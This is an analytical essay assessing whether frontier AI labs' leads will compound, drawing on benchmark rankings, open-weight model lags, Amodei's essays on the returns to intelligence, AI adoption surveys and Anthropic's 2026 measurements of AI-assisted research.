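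OpenAI's lead was never very large or secure. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026, the model scored about five points more than the best public model from any other company. The top score had been rising by about 1.3 points a month since GPT-5, so five points was nearly four months of progress. Anthropic nearly closed the gap in 47 days with Claude Fable 5, which scores 161.0 to GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.3.

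That difference is too small to be meaningful. ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead by one point, but it used an earlier or later set of estimates, because Epoch recalculates all the scores as it adds models and tests. Epoch notes that it counts any increase as a change of leader, and that some leads would last longer if it required the increase to be statistically significant.

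In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 65 on a different index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates their releases to 9 and 10 November, and the release of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to the 17th. Even Anthropic's own comparison had the Google model ahead on one test of automation. Nobody could tell from these releases which of the three companies would have the best model by the spring.

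### Companies outside the leading group

The narrower reading of the prediction has been more accurate. xAI and DeepSeek started in 2023, and Meta rebuilt its AI research in 2025 after disappointing results, so they are test cases for whether a newcomer or an established company can catch up. The table compares each of their spring 2026 models, and two from other Chinese companies, with an earlier leading model that still scored slightly higher on Epoch's index. The last column gives the time between the two releases.

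| Company and model | Released | Score | Earlier leader still ahead | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 154.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro (154.7) | 4 |
| xAI, Grok 4.3 Beta | 17 April 2026 | 148.9 | GPT-5 (150.0) | 8 |
| DeepSeek, V4-Pro | 24 April 2026 | 149.7 | GPT-5 (150.0) | 8½ |
| Alibaba, Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 153.2 | Gemini 3 Pro (153.4) | 6 |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 152.7 | Gemini 3 Pro (153.4) | 7 |

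The score differences in each row are well within the margin of error, so these lags are rough. DeepSeek puts its own lag behind the leaders lower, at three to six months, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). xAI appears to have lost ground since July 2025, when Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3 within three months. But it has released at least one newer model, Grok 4.5, so its position may have changed. Meta came closest, and by July it had also released Muse Spark 1.1, which might still not match the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity*.

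In the period Epoch AI analysed, no company outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google led its index. Epoch also found that every leading model since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, provide a longer record because several of these companies release their best models that way. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the overall leader by three months on average, or about seven points. For January to May 2026, it put the lag at four months and eight points. Epoch AI calculated the lag in months by taking the best open-weight model available each day and finding the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag would have been six months if it had required the open-weight model to have the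 higher score.

The increase from three months to four is not much evidence that leads are compounding. The two estimates cover different periods, and the eight-point gap has an error range of seven to eleven points. Other measures differ on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months at hacking tasks, down from six to ten. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for the same kind of skill, and one of about seven months on a test of understanding furniture assembly from photographs.

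Using a different index can halve the measured lag. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that, on the Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 had matched a version of GPT-5.4 that was only 3.4 months old. Epoch's scores, however, put GLM-5.2 more than three points below GPT-5.4. Public tests in general may also make followers look closer to the leaders than they are, because developers can tune their models to them. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

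A more basic difficulty is that published lags typically measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, rather than how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. If the leader speeds up and the follower does not, the follower might look four months behind by that measure and still need 16 months to reach the leader's current level. A compounding lead would therefore show up late in the published figures.

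Even if the lag stays constant, the follower never catches up. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes something closer to a cycle, in which one lab makes an advance and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and narrow the gap. In that pattern, leads can be large without becoming permanent, though it doesn't guarantee that the next lead will close.

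Some companies may trail the leading labs for reasons that don't support Anthropic's prediction. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but bans on shipping advanced chips. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that in 2026 he told investors he needed 200,000 of Huawei's chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could supply 16,000. American export policy is holding DeepSeek back, and it would do so even if being ahead gave the leading labs no further advantage.

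### Unreleased and copied models

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, and Epoch warns that the leading labs don't always release their most capable ones. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, for example, it was five points ahead of Anthropic on public scores, which made a close race look like a clear lead. Anthropic already had an unreleased model, Mythos, and Transformer judged GPT-5.5 similar to Mythos at carrying out cyberattacks, if slightly worse.

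So a lab can have a hidden lead, though in this case its main rival turned out to be about as good. Companies further back are in a worse position. According to Transformer, OpenAI planned to run its automated research intern on around eight times as much effective compute as DeepSeek had in total. If such research starts to produce results inside the company, its models could improve for months before the change appeared in any public index.

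Copying, by contrast, narrows the visible gap. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one to acquire some of its abilities cheaply. Fast Company Middle East reports an allegation that one actor prompted Google's Gemini more than 100,000 times to learn how it works. Senior American officials made a similar complaint in July about Kimi K3, a strong model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Transformer pointed out that nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of the model's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' own ideas.

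Catching up by copying still counts against Anthropic's prediction, which made no exception for it. But distillation works only on models the copier can use. If a leader kept its best model for its own research, rivals could no longer train on its answers, and outsiders could no longer measure its lead. The short lags of 2023 to 2026 may therefore depend on the leaders continuing to sell access to their best models.

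### When the prediction comes due

Anthropic predicted that the companies that trained the best 2025 and 2026 models would not be caught in the cycles that followed, and those cycles have hardly begun. It allowed 18 months to build Claude-Next. If a cycle still takes about that long, the first one after 2026 will end in mid-2028, though the labs now release new models much more often.

The leaders of 2026 don't have the kind of advantage over one another required for the prediction to come true. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep overtaking each other in 2027 and 2028, the prediction will have failed on its broad reading, whatever happens to the rest of the industry.

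The narrower reading will be wrong if a company such as Meta or xAI, months behind in 2026, has the best model in 2028. If all such companies are still half a year behind then, Anthropic will have been right that outsiders couldn't catch up. That alone wouldn't show that the leaders' advantage had compounded, because the cost of models and the shortage of chips could have been enough to keep the others out.

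## Amodei's 2024 essay on the limits of what intelligence can do

In October 2024, eighteen months after Anthropic told investors that the leading labs might soon be too far ahead to catch, its chief executive, Amodei, published *Machines of Loving Grace*. He described a world in which AI cures most diseases, lifts billions of people out of poverty and helps democracy spread, all within about a decade. He explained at length why this would take years rather than days. He also hoped that a coalition of democracies could turn a lead in AI into a lasting one.

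These two ideas are in tension. If obstacles in the outside world limit what even a very intelligent machine can do, it isn't obvious why they wouldn't also limit a country using one to stay ahead.

### A country of geniuses

Amodei assumes that powerful AI has arrived, which he thought could happen as early as 2026, and considers the five to ten years after its arrival. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person could do remotely with a computer, and can work on its own for days or weeks. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

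Amodei rejects the view that such a country would transform the world almost instantly by making itself ever more intelligent and solving every scientific and engineering problem in days. Hardware takes time to build, he argues, and biological experiments take time to run. He finds it equally implausible that the country would achieve very little because the real obstacles to progress are missing data or stubborn institutions. He can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very clever people would make much faster progress, especially if they could direct work in the real world.

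To find the truth in between, Amodei borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots doesn't help much. He proposes asking how much faster or better a task gets done with more intelligence, which he calls the returns to intelligence. He also proposes asking what runs short when intelligence is plentiful, and lists five things.

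- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.
- Data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them. Greater intelligence might help them build a bigger accelerator sooner, but they would still need the accelerator.
- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If errors in a forecast double every day, measurements a thousand times as accurate extend the forecast by only ten days.
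- Human constraints. Laws, habits and governments change slowly, and an AI that shared human aims wouldn't want to break the law or harm people to get round them. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear greatly reduced the impact of nuclear power and supersonic flight, which both worked.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and a square centimetre of chip can hold only so many transistors before they become unreliable.

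### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei, a former biologist, works out the argument most fully for biology. He thinks a very small number of major discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of the field's progress. Most are tools for measuring living things or intervening in them precisely, such as genome sequencing or CRISPR, a technique for editing genes. He believes such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast with many more talented researchers.

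Amodei's evidence is that the same few people often make several major discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but needed another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects were often cheap afterthoughts, so money doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. This is decent evidence that cleverness matters, but it doesn't establish that the effect is tenfold. People who make one great discovery also get better laboratories and colleagues, which would help them make another even if they were no more skilled than their rivals.

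If discoveries come ten times as fast, biologists would make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. Amodei is "very skeptical" that they could make a century of progress in one year. Yet he is open to the idea that they could make a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, which at first looks like a stronger claim.

The two judgements fit together because experiments have a minimum length but can run side by side. Suppose a new treatment needs five rounds of experiments, each round takes a year, and each depends on the last. One team will have a treatment after five years. A thousand teams working on different diseases will have a thousand treatments by then, but none sooner. More geniuses would produce more treatments, but would shorten the wait for the first one only if they needed fewer rounds or found quicker experiments.

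Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, so researchers need a very large trial to detect the benefit. The number of patients required falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug with five times the benefit needs about one twenty-fifth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks they arguably should have done so in about two. If each drug takes about a year from start to finish and developers can work on many at once, he sees room for radical change within a decade, even with clinical trials.

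Amodei's forecast is gradual only in comparison with a singularity that takes days. He guessed that cancer cases and deaths could fall by 95 per cent or more, that doctors could probably cure most mental illness, and that the human lifespan could double to 150. He imagined all this happening 7 to 12 years after he wrote the essay, between 2031 and 2036. His "dream scenario" for poor countries is growth of 20 per cent a year, which would double their economies in a little under four years. That is about the rate Christiano used to define a slow takeoff for the whole world.

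Amodei expected some readers to find even this tame. In a footnote, he wrote that tame was good for society and that the pace he described was probably near the limit of what people could absorb "without extreme turbulence".

### Whether the limits can hold

Some critics object that Amodei never shows that AI couldn't get around these limits. They say he describes what takes a long time today without showing that millions of geniuses could find no quicker way, and no civilisation has ever put that much intellectual effort into a single bottleneck. They also doubt that AI would stay near the level of the best humans for a decade. A much more intelligent system might design molecular machines or build enough laboratory robots to run far more experiments at once.

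In his 2024 essay, Amodei expects other factors to limit intelligence severely at first, but he writes that over time "intelligence itself increasingly routes around the other factors". AI might replace experiments on live animals with experiments on cells, make human trials cheaper, or help reform how trials work. He lists five limits and calls only physical laws absolute.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about when the detours become available. In the example with five year-long rounds, suppose that after two years AI develops a simulation that does the work of each remaining round in a month. The treatment is then ready after two years and three months instead of five. Amodei gives much stronger reasons to think the first rounds would be slow than to think the later ones would be.

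Amodei's forecast may also be restrained because it describes a pace he would welcome as well as one he considers likely. An AI that respected people's wishes would hold back from some changes it could make, and his remark about turbulence suggests he would want it to. In that case, his five to ten years wouldn't be an estimate of the fastest AI could change the world, and a less careful owner could go faster.

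The economist Tyler Cowen expected slower progress than Amodei did. In Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, he wrote that he saw human imperfections and existing laws and institutions as tighter constraints than Amodei did, but he did not estimate how much they would slow progress. Amodei was less confident about economic growth than about medicine, because an economy involves more human constraints and is harder to predict. Even for medicine, he thought it would take five to ten years for perhaps half of AI's health benefits to reach the poorest countries.

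### The footnote and the durable advantage

Amodei discusses self-improving AI in the essay's tenth footnote. He thinks powerful AI will probably help create even more powerful AI, but that the effect will be "smaller than you might imagine" because the returns to intelligence diminish. He expects AI to keep getting smarter quickly, but says other factors will eventually limit its effect, and that those factors matter most to the speed of science "outside AI".

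Those last two words narrow the footnote's claim. Amodei doesn't predict that the loop will stall inside a lab. A system could become a thousand times more capable in a year, and its owners would still have to wait for experiments on mice to finish.

In the essay's section on peace and governance, Amodei sets out an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, scale up quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. It would need only a clear advantage at the start, "even just a temporary one". Democracies might then be able to "parlay their AI superiority into a durable advantage". He calls the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed, and says it would be very difficult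 to achieve.

These passages are consistent. The footnote is a forecast about the speed of science, while the strategy is a hope about which countries will hold power. The lead would also belong to a coalition of states, so the essay doesn't predict that Anthropic or any other lab will pull away from its competitors.

The strategy Amodei described in 2024 also doesn't need a compounding lead. The coalition could stay ahead because it had chips its adversaries lacked and because more and more countries joined it. An adversary without chips could not speed up, so it would fall further behind even if AI never improved itself.

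In January 2025, after DeepSeek had come close to American models at lower cost, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that if export controls kept China from getting millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have powerful AI, at least for a while. He was unsure whether this would last, but he thought their lead could become durable "because AI systems can eventually help make even smarter AI systems".

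Amodei had played down the feedback loop in October, but he now gave it as a reason why a lead might last. The two views are consistent only if extra intelligence helps more in a contest between countries than in a biology laboratory, or if winning such a contest takes less extra intelligence than transforming medicine does.

The advantage might also not last as long as Amodei hoped. Some critics expect China to steal the first very powerful models almost immediately. China might lack the chips to run many copies, but then the coalition's lead would depend on how long the chip shortage lasted and little on self-improvement. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that the whole strategy is fundamentally flawed and against US national security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

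### Why a slow science might still be a fast weapon

Amodei expected the returns to intelligence to vary from task to task, and never claimed they were low everywhere. So one could defend him by saying that they are low where experiments are slow and high in software, hacking and strategy.

This is most convincing for hacking. An attacker can try a method on a private copy of a program and see within seconds whether it works. The program itself supplies much of the data needed, and a hostile government won't wait for anyone's permission. Hardly any of the five limits would slow the attacker down much. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had already "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape".

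Drones are a harder case, since they require factories and batteries. Strategy may be harder still, because a general can't fight the same war twice to compare plans, and the enemy's decisions are difficult to predict. Strategists are therefore more like Amodei's particle physicists, who have many theories and little data, than like programmers. He did think in 2024 that organising resistance to a dictator took skills with high returns to intelligence, but he offered only the example of one admired activist, without any measurement. Software isn't entirely exempt either, because he listed "our existing software infrastructure" among the things whose speed is limited.

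A better defence is that success in a contest depends on relative ability. An army only has to be better than the army it is fighting, whereas a cancer is no easier to cure when other laboratories are slow. Suppose AI cuts the time needed to develop a new air-defence system from ten years to five. That would fall well short of a singularity, but it would be a big advantage over an enemy that still needed ten years. Modest returns to intelligence could therefore produce a decisive advantage, provided that the other side couldn't get the same returns soon afterwards.

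By 2026 Amodei was describing "enormous returns to intelligence in terms of power in the world", rather than the modest returns he had described earlier. He wrote that these returns, together with the pace of AI, could allow a surprise seizure of power. He imagined a country of 100 million geniuses that assigned 10 million each to military strategy, making drones, weapons research and intelligence work. He suggested that a nation only three years behind could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

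Amodei's comparison of Marines from 1945 with swordsmen from 1450 seems too strong given his own earlier figures. He expected biology to make about ten years of ordinary progress in each year. At that rate, a three-year lead would equal 30 years of progress, so the Marines would be fighting the army of 1915, which had machine guns, heavy artillery and aircraft. Each year would have to produce about 165 years of progress for them to face swordsmen from 1450. He was very sceptical that biology could make 100 years of progress in one, and new weapons also need prototypes, tests and factories.

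He may have meant only that the weaker side would be helpless, and that doesn't require a gap of five centuries. The United States and Japan had mostly comparable weapons in 1945, except that the United States had the atomic bomb. If AI produced something similar, a three-year lead could be more than enough. But the argument would then depend on such a weapon being possible, and on its working before the other side had it too.

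In the same 2026 essay, Amodei still expects medicine to advance slowly. He notes that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process in America and Europe, and warns that without reform, AI will "simply jam or overload this system". He therefore told the same readers that intelligence would bring power quickly and medical benefits slowly, which supports the view that he sees a real difference between fields.

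His view of the economy fits that division less well. In 2024 he listed it among the areas where human constraints and complexity made him less confident. In 2026 he thought AI could bring "extremely rapid and robust economic growth", and that AI's ability to build better AI might speed up that growth further. He didn't explain which of the constraints had weakened. The two views may differ partly because the earlier passage was mainly about whether poor countries could catch up, while the later one was mainly about the United States.

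He had also become more worried about who might hold the advantage. He cited the East India Company as a business that had taken on some of the powers of a state, and feared that AI could not "safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". This is closer to the idea of a runaway lab than anything in the 2024 essay. But he was comparing the power of AI companies with that of governments and the public, and he didn't say that one company's lead over the others would grow.

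### How far AI has spread

The spread of existing AI systems is a partial test of whether impact lags capability, although nobody can check a forecast about the decade after powerful AI until powerful AI exists. On capability, Amodei says that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

Ordinary businesses have adopted AI more slowly. From December 2025 to early May 2026, between 17 and 20 per cent of American businesses said they had used AI in the previous two weeks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share was about 40 per cent in the information sector and 14 per cent in retail. Use grew among firms with at least 20 employees but didn't change significantly among smaller ones.

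Adoption then seems to have sped up. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's page based on the Census survey, puts the national share of businesses using AI at 17.3 per cent in early November 2025, 19.8 per cent at the start of May 2026 and 24.6 per cent in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. The share rose about twice as fast after May as before. Even so, three-quarters of businesses hadn't used AI for anything in the previous fortnight.

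AI use among health care and social assistance businesses was above the national average, at 27.6 per cent. This could still be compatible with the common prediction that AI will change medicine slowly, because a clinic that uses AI to write letters counts as a user even if its patients notice no difference in their treatment.

Long-term trends in AI adoption are hard to read because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It used to ask about AI "in producing goods or services" and now asks about AI "in any business function", which includes simple uses such as drafting emails. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, therefore treats the old and new figures as separate series. He also recalls a September 2025 chart that appeared to show adoption slowing. Under the new question, use among large firms rose steadily over 2026, so the apparent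 slowdown was a poor predictor of later adoption.

Firms have been fairly good at predicting their own behaviour. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), around 9 per cent planned at the beginning of 2025 to be using AI within six months, and about that share were using it by the end of June. In the first months of 2026, 20 to 23 per cent expected to be using it within six months, and the October figure was slightly above that range. This looks more like businesses carrying out ordinary plans than a sudden transformation.

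Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on whom a survey counts. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a special supplement to the Census survey, reports a much higher rate when it weights firms by their number of employees than when it counts them equally. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the share of firms with the share of individuals who use generative AI for work. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports an even higher figure from a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small-business owners who had been through the bank's own training programme.

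| Group | Period | Share using AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| US firms, weighted by employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Individuals, for work | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
| US firms with 250 or more employees | Average of six surveys to October 2026 | 40.7% | Willison |
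| Goldman Sachs programme alumni | August 2026 | 86% | The Tribune |

The Goldman Sachs figure is a poor guide to small businesses in general, because owners who sign up for a business course are probably keener than most to try new tools. But even among these owners, adoption can be shallow. Only 15 per cent had fully integrated AI into their core operations, and 84 per cent of those who used AI said it hadn't changed the size of their workforce. Use was also limited in the Census supplement, where 57 per cent of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions.

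More businesses use AI than report a financial benefit from it. Among the small businesses in PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, 74 per cent used AI at least occasionally, but only 44 per cent described the impact on their finances as mostly or completely positive, and 27 per cent had seen no financial impact so far.

Those numbers are consistent with Amodei's claim that habits and institutions slow AI down, but there are other explanations. Existing AI may not be good enough at many jobs, a problem that better models would solve. Profits are also an imperfect measure, because if every firm in an industry uses AI to cut its costs, competition may push prices down, which benefits customers but leaves profits unchanged.

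## Anthropic's 2026 warnings about AI that builds AI

In 2024, Amodei dealt with self-improving AI in a footnote. By November 2026, he wanted Congress to limit how fast companies could let AI build its own successors. In between, Anthropic published increasingly urgent accounts of how much of its own research Claude was doing. These were mostly about how fast AI was improving, and much less about which company would benefit. In the interview where Amodei came closest to claiming that Anthropic's lead would compound, he also predicted a "soft takeoff".

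### The loop starts

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that AI was already substantially speeding up Anthropic's work on its next models because it wrote much of the company's code. He thought this feedback loop "may be only 1–2 years away" from the point where one generation of AI builds the next autonomously. He gave powerful AI "a decent chance" of arriving within that time and a very strong chance of arriving within the next few years.

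Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a probability for a similar forecast in May. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he saw at least a 60 per cent chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028. That deadline is almost three years after Amodei's essay, so Clark could be right even if Amodei's earliest date passes without such a system.

Amodei asked his readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027 and thinking ten times as fast as everyone else. He worried, among other things, that a dictator or a "rogue corporate actor" might control them and dominate the world. So he took seriously the idea that a company could have an overwhelming advantage over the rest of the world, but he didn't discuss how far ahead of other AI labs it would be.

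### A growing advantage in a soft takeoff

In February, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why the company with the best coding model hadn't gained a lasting advantage if AI was helping to build better AI. Patel saw only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind "shifting around the podium every few months".

Amodei answered that "there's an advantage that's gradually growing". He guessed that coding models were speeding up the overall work by 15 to 20 per cent, up from perhaps 5 per cent six months earlier. He said 5 per cent had been too little to notice, which was why several companies had been at roughly the same point. He expected the effect to keep snowballing, but he also described everything that was happening as "soft takeoff, soft, smooth exponentials".

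These two claims are compatible, because a lead can grow smoothly. It would also grow slowly at first. Suppose AI makes Anthropic 20 per cent faster and a rival gets no help from AI. In a year, Anthropic does work that would have taken 14.4 months without AI, and gains 2.4 months on its rival. If the rival's own AI makes it 15 per cent faster, Anthropic gains only 0.6 months, and one delayed release could wipe that out. But if the two speed-ups grew to 100 and 50 per cent, Anthropic would gain six months a year.

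How much the lead grows therefore depends on the difference between the labs' speed-ups. That difference might stay small because, as Amodei mentioned, Anthropic was "not perfectly good" at stopping other AI companies from using its models internally. A lab that sells access to its best coding model may give its competitors part of the same speed-up.

Patel doubted that the speed-up was real. He cited a study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI but were actually about 20 per cent less productive. Amodei replied that the gain was "really unambiguous" inside Anthropic. He said the company was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself and could see the results in its model launches. This isn't very strong evidence, because companies under pressure also misjudge their own productivity, and a lab with more chips and staff would launch better models even without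 a speed-up from AI.

They also disagreed about the rest of the economy. Patel called diffusion, the spread of a technology into use, "cope", an excuse people make when a model can't do something. He argued that bringing in an AI should be easier than hiring a person, because an AI can read a company's files in minutes and a firm can copy a model that has already proved itself. Amodei said that any developer can start using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, immediately, but large companies adopt it many months after start-ups because lawyers and security staff have to approve it and managers have to justify the cost to one another. He expected AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast".

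Amodei said that nobody had a "country of geniuses" yet and that everyone in Washington would know if somebody did. He wasn't using diffusion to explain why an existing AGI had so little effect. Patel's objection would be a good reply to someone who was.

### How much compute to buy

Patel then asked why Anthropic wasn't buying as much compute as it could get, given that Amodei thought AI might match Nobel Prize winners within a year or two. Amodei's forecast of fast progress implies that a lab should want the biggest data centre it can find. But he also expects slower diffusion, and the same data centre could ruin the lab if customers take years to pay for what the AI can do.

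Amodei explained that a lab has to reserve computing power one or two years in advance. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026, after growing roughly tenfold a year. Two more years at that rate would bring it to $1 trillion. But if Anthropic committed to $1 trillion a year of compute and revenue came to $800 billion, he said, nothing could prevent bankruptcy. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would reach only $250 billion.

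He thought the trillions might start to arrive a year or two after powerful AI did, or perhaps as late as five years after, though he doubted it would take that long. He said health workers are still trying to eradicate polio some 50 years after getting a vaccine, but that most uses of AI should spread much more easily.

This answer is good evidence that Amodei really believes diffusion will take time, because he was basing a major spending decision on that belief. He said Anthropic was spending somewhat less on compute than some of its competitors.

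His caution could also lose Anthropic its position, because a rival that bet correctly on faster growth would own more compute. Tenfold annual growth would have brought Anthropic's annualised revenue to about $26 billion by the end of May 2026, but it had reached $47 billion. So in those months at least, Anthropic could have afforded to buy more compute.

### What Anthropic measured

In June, Anthropic published much more detail about its own work in *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. The paper includes several measures of what Claude could do and how much work it was doing.

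| Measure | Earlier result | Later result | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026 | Counts lines of code, not their value |
| Speed-up of a small training program | About 3x in May 2025 | About 52x in April 2026 | Depends on how slow the original code was |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26% in late 2025 | 76% in May 2026 | A Claude model judged success |
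| Suggested a better next step than the researcher | 51% in November 2025 | 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone off course |

The first figure covers code that Anthropic has merged into its codebase and can trace to Claude. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90 per cent or more, but their estimate includes scripts and experimental code. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Favaro and Clark admit that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

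In March, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company thought the truth was somewhat lower. A month earlier, Amodei had put the overall speed-up at 15 to 20 per cent. Both figures could be right if AI makes a fifth of the work four times as fast. All the work would then take 0.8 + 0.2/4 = 0.85 of the original time, making the lab about 18 per cent faster. The staff also had a newer model and were estimating their own output, which can grow a lot while everyone still waits for the same experiments to finish.

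The 52-fold speed-up comes from a test in which Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude has clearly become very good at this kind of task, but Anthropic warns that the figure isn't a real-world training speed-up, because most programs don't have that much room for improvement. Comparing models on the same code is more informative than the 52-fold figure itself.

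Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour, then showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64 per cent of the time. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. So Claude can often improve on a researcher who is about to make a mistake, but it would often make things worse if it always chose the next step.

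A group of Claude agents has also carried out a whole project, on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

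In September, Anthropic reported that, by a broader measure, Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it.

### Whether research itself has accelerated

AI can take over a larger share of research without speeding it up in proportion. In its September system card, a report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, took the evidence to show that AI had reached a higher level but was not improving any faster.

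The evidence for acceleration became stronger in November. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" around twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI. This estimate is newer than the system card and comes from outside the company. But AI does best on well-specified tasks, so progress on harder research problems may not have sped up as much.

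Even a doubling of pace might be a one-time increase. Suppose a lab makes one unit of progress in the first year and two in the second. If its pace then stays the same, it will have made seven units after four years. If its pace keeps doubling every year, it will have made 15. The two scenarios are identical until the third year, and METR's comparison covers only one year of change.

### Three futures

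Favaro and Clark describe three ways the trend could continue. In the first, which they think is unlikely, progress stalls, perhaps because good research judgement doesn't come from scaling up existing methods or because chips and electricity run short. Even then, they expect existing AI to spread, so that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000.

In the second, AI does most AI development while people choose the direction and check the results. A company of 100 people might then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Favaro and Clark think the evidence points to this scenario. In the third, AI designs and builds its own successors, and the speed of progress depends on compute and on how quickly AI finds more efficient methods.

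People would be the main bottleneck in the second future. Claude already writes code faster than Anthropic's staff can review it, and employees have more ideas than the company can pursue. Favaro and Clark cite Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how fast the whole can go. Under that law, OpenAI's research could go at most five times as fast if people still did a fifth of the work.

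They nevertheless claim that their evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never learns to choose good problems. That seems too strong. If people keep doing 5 per cent of the work and never get faster at it, the lab can become at most 20 times as fast. That would be an extraordinary change, but the gains would eventually level off unless AI kept reducing the human share of the work or helping people do that share faster.

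In the third future, Favaro and Clark still expect daily life to change more slowly than AI. More intelligent AI still couldn't show what a drug does over decades of use, or let a country hold an election earlier than its constitution allows. These limits would slow change for most people even if the laboratory "runs at the speed of compute". The forecast therefore includes both fast self-improvement and gradual impact.

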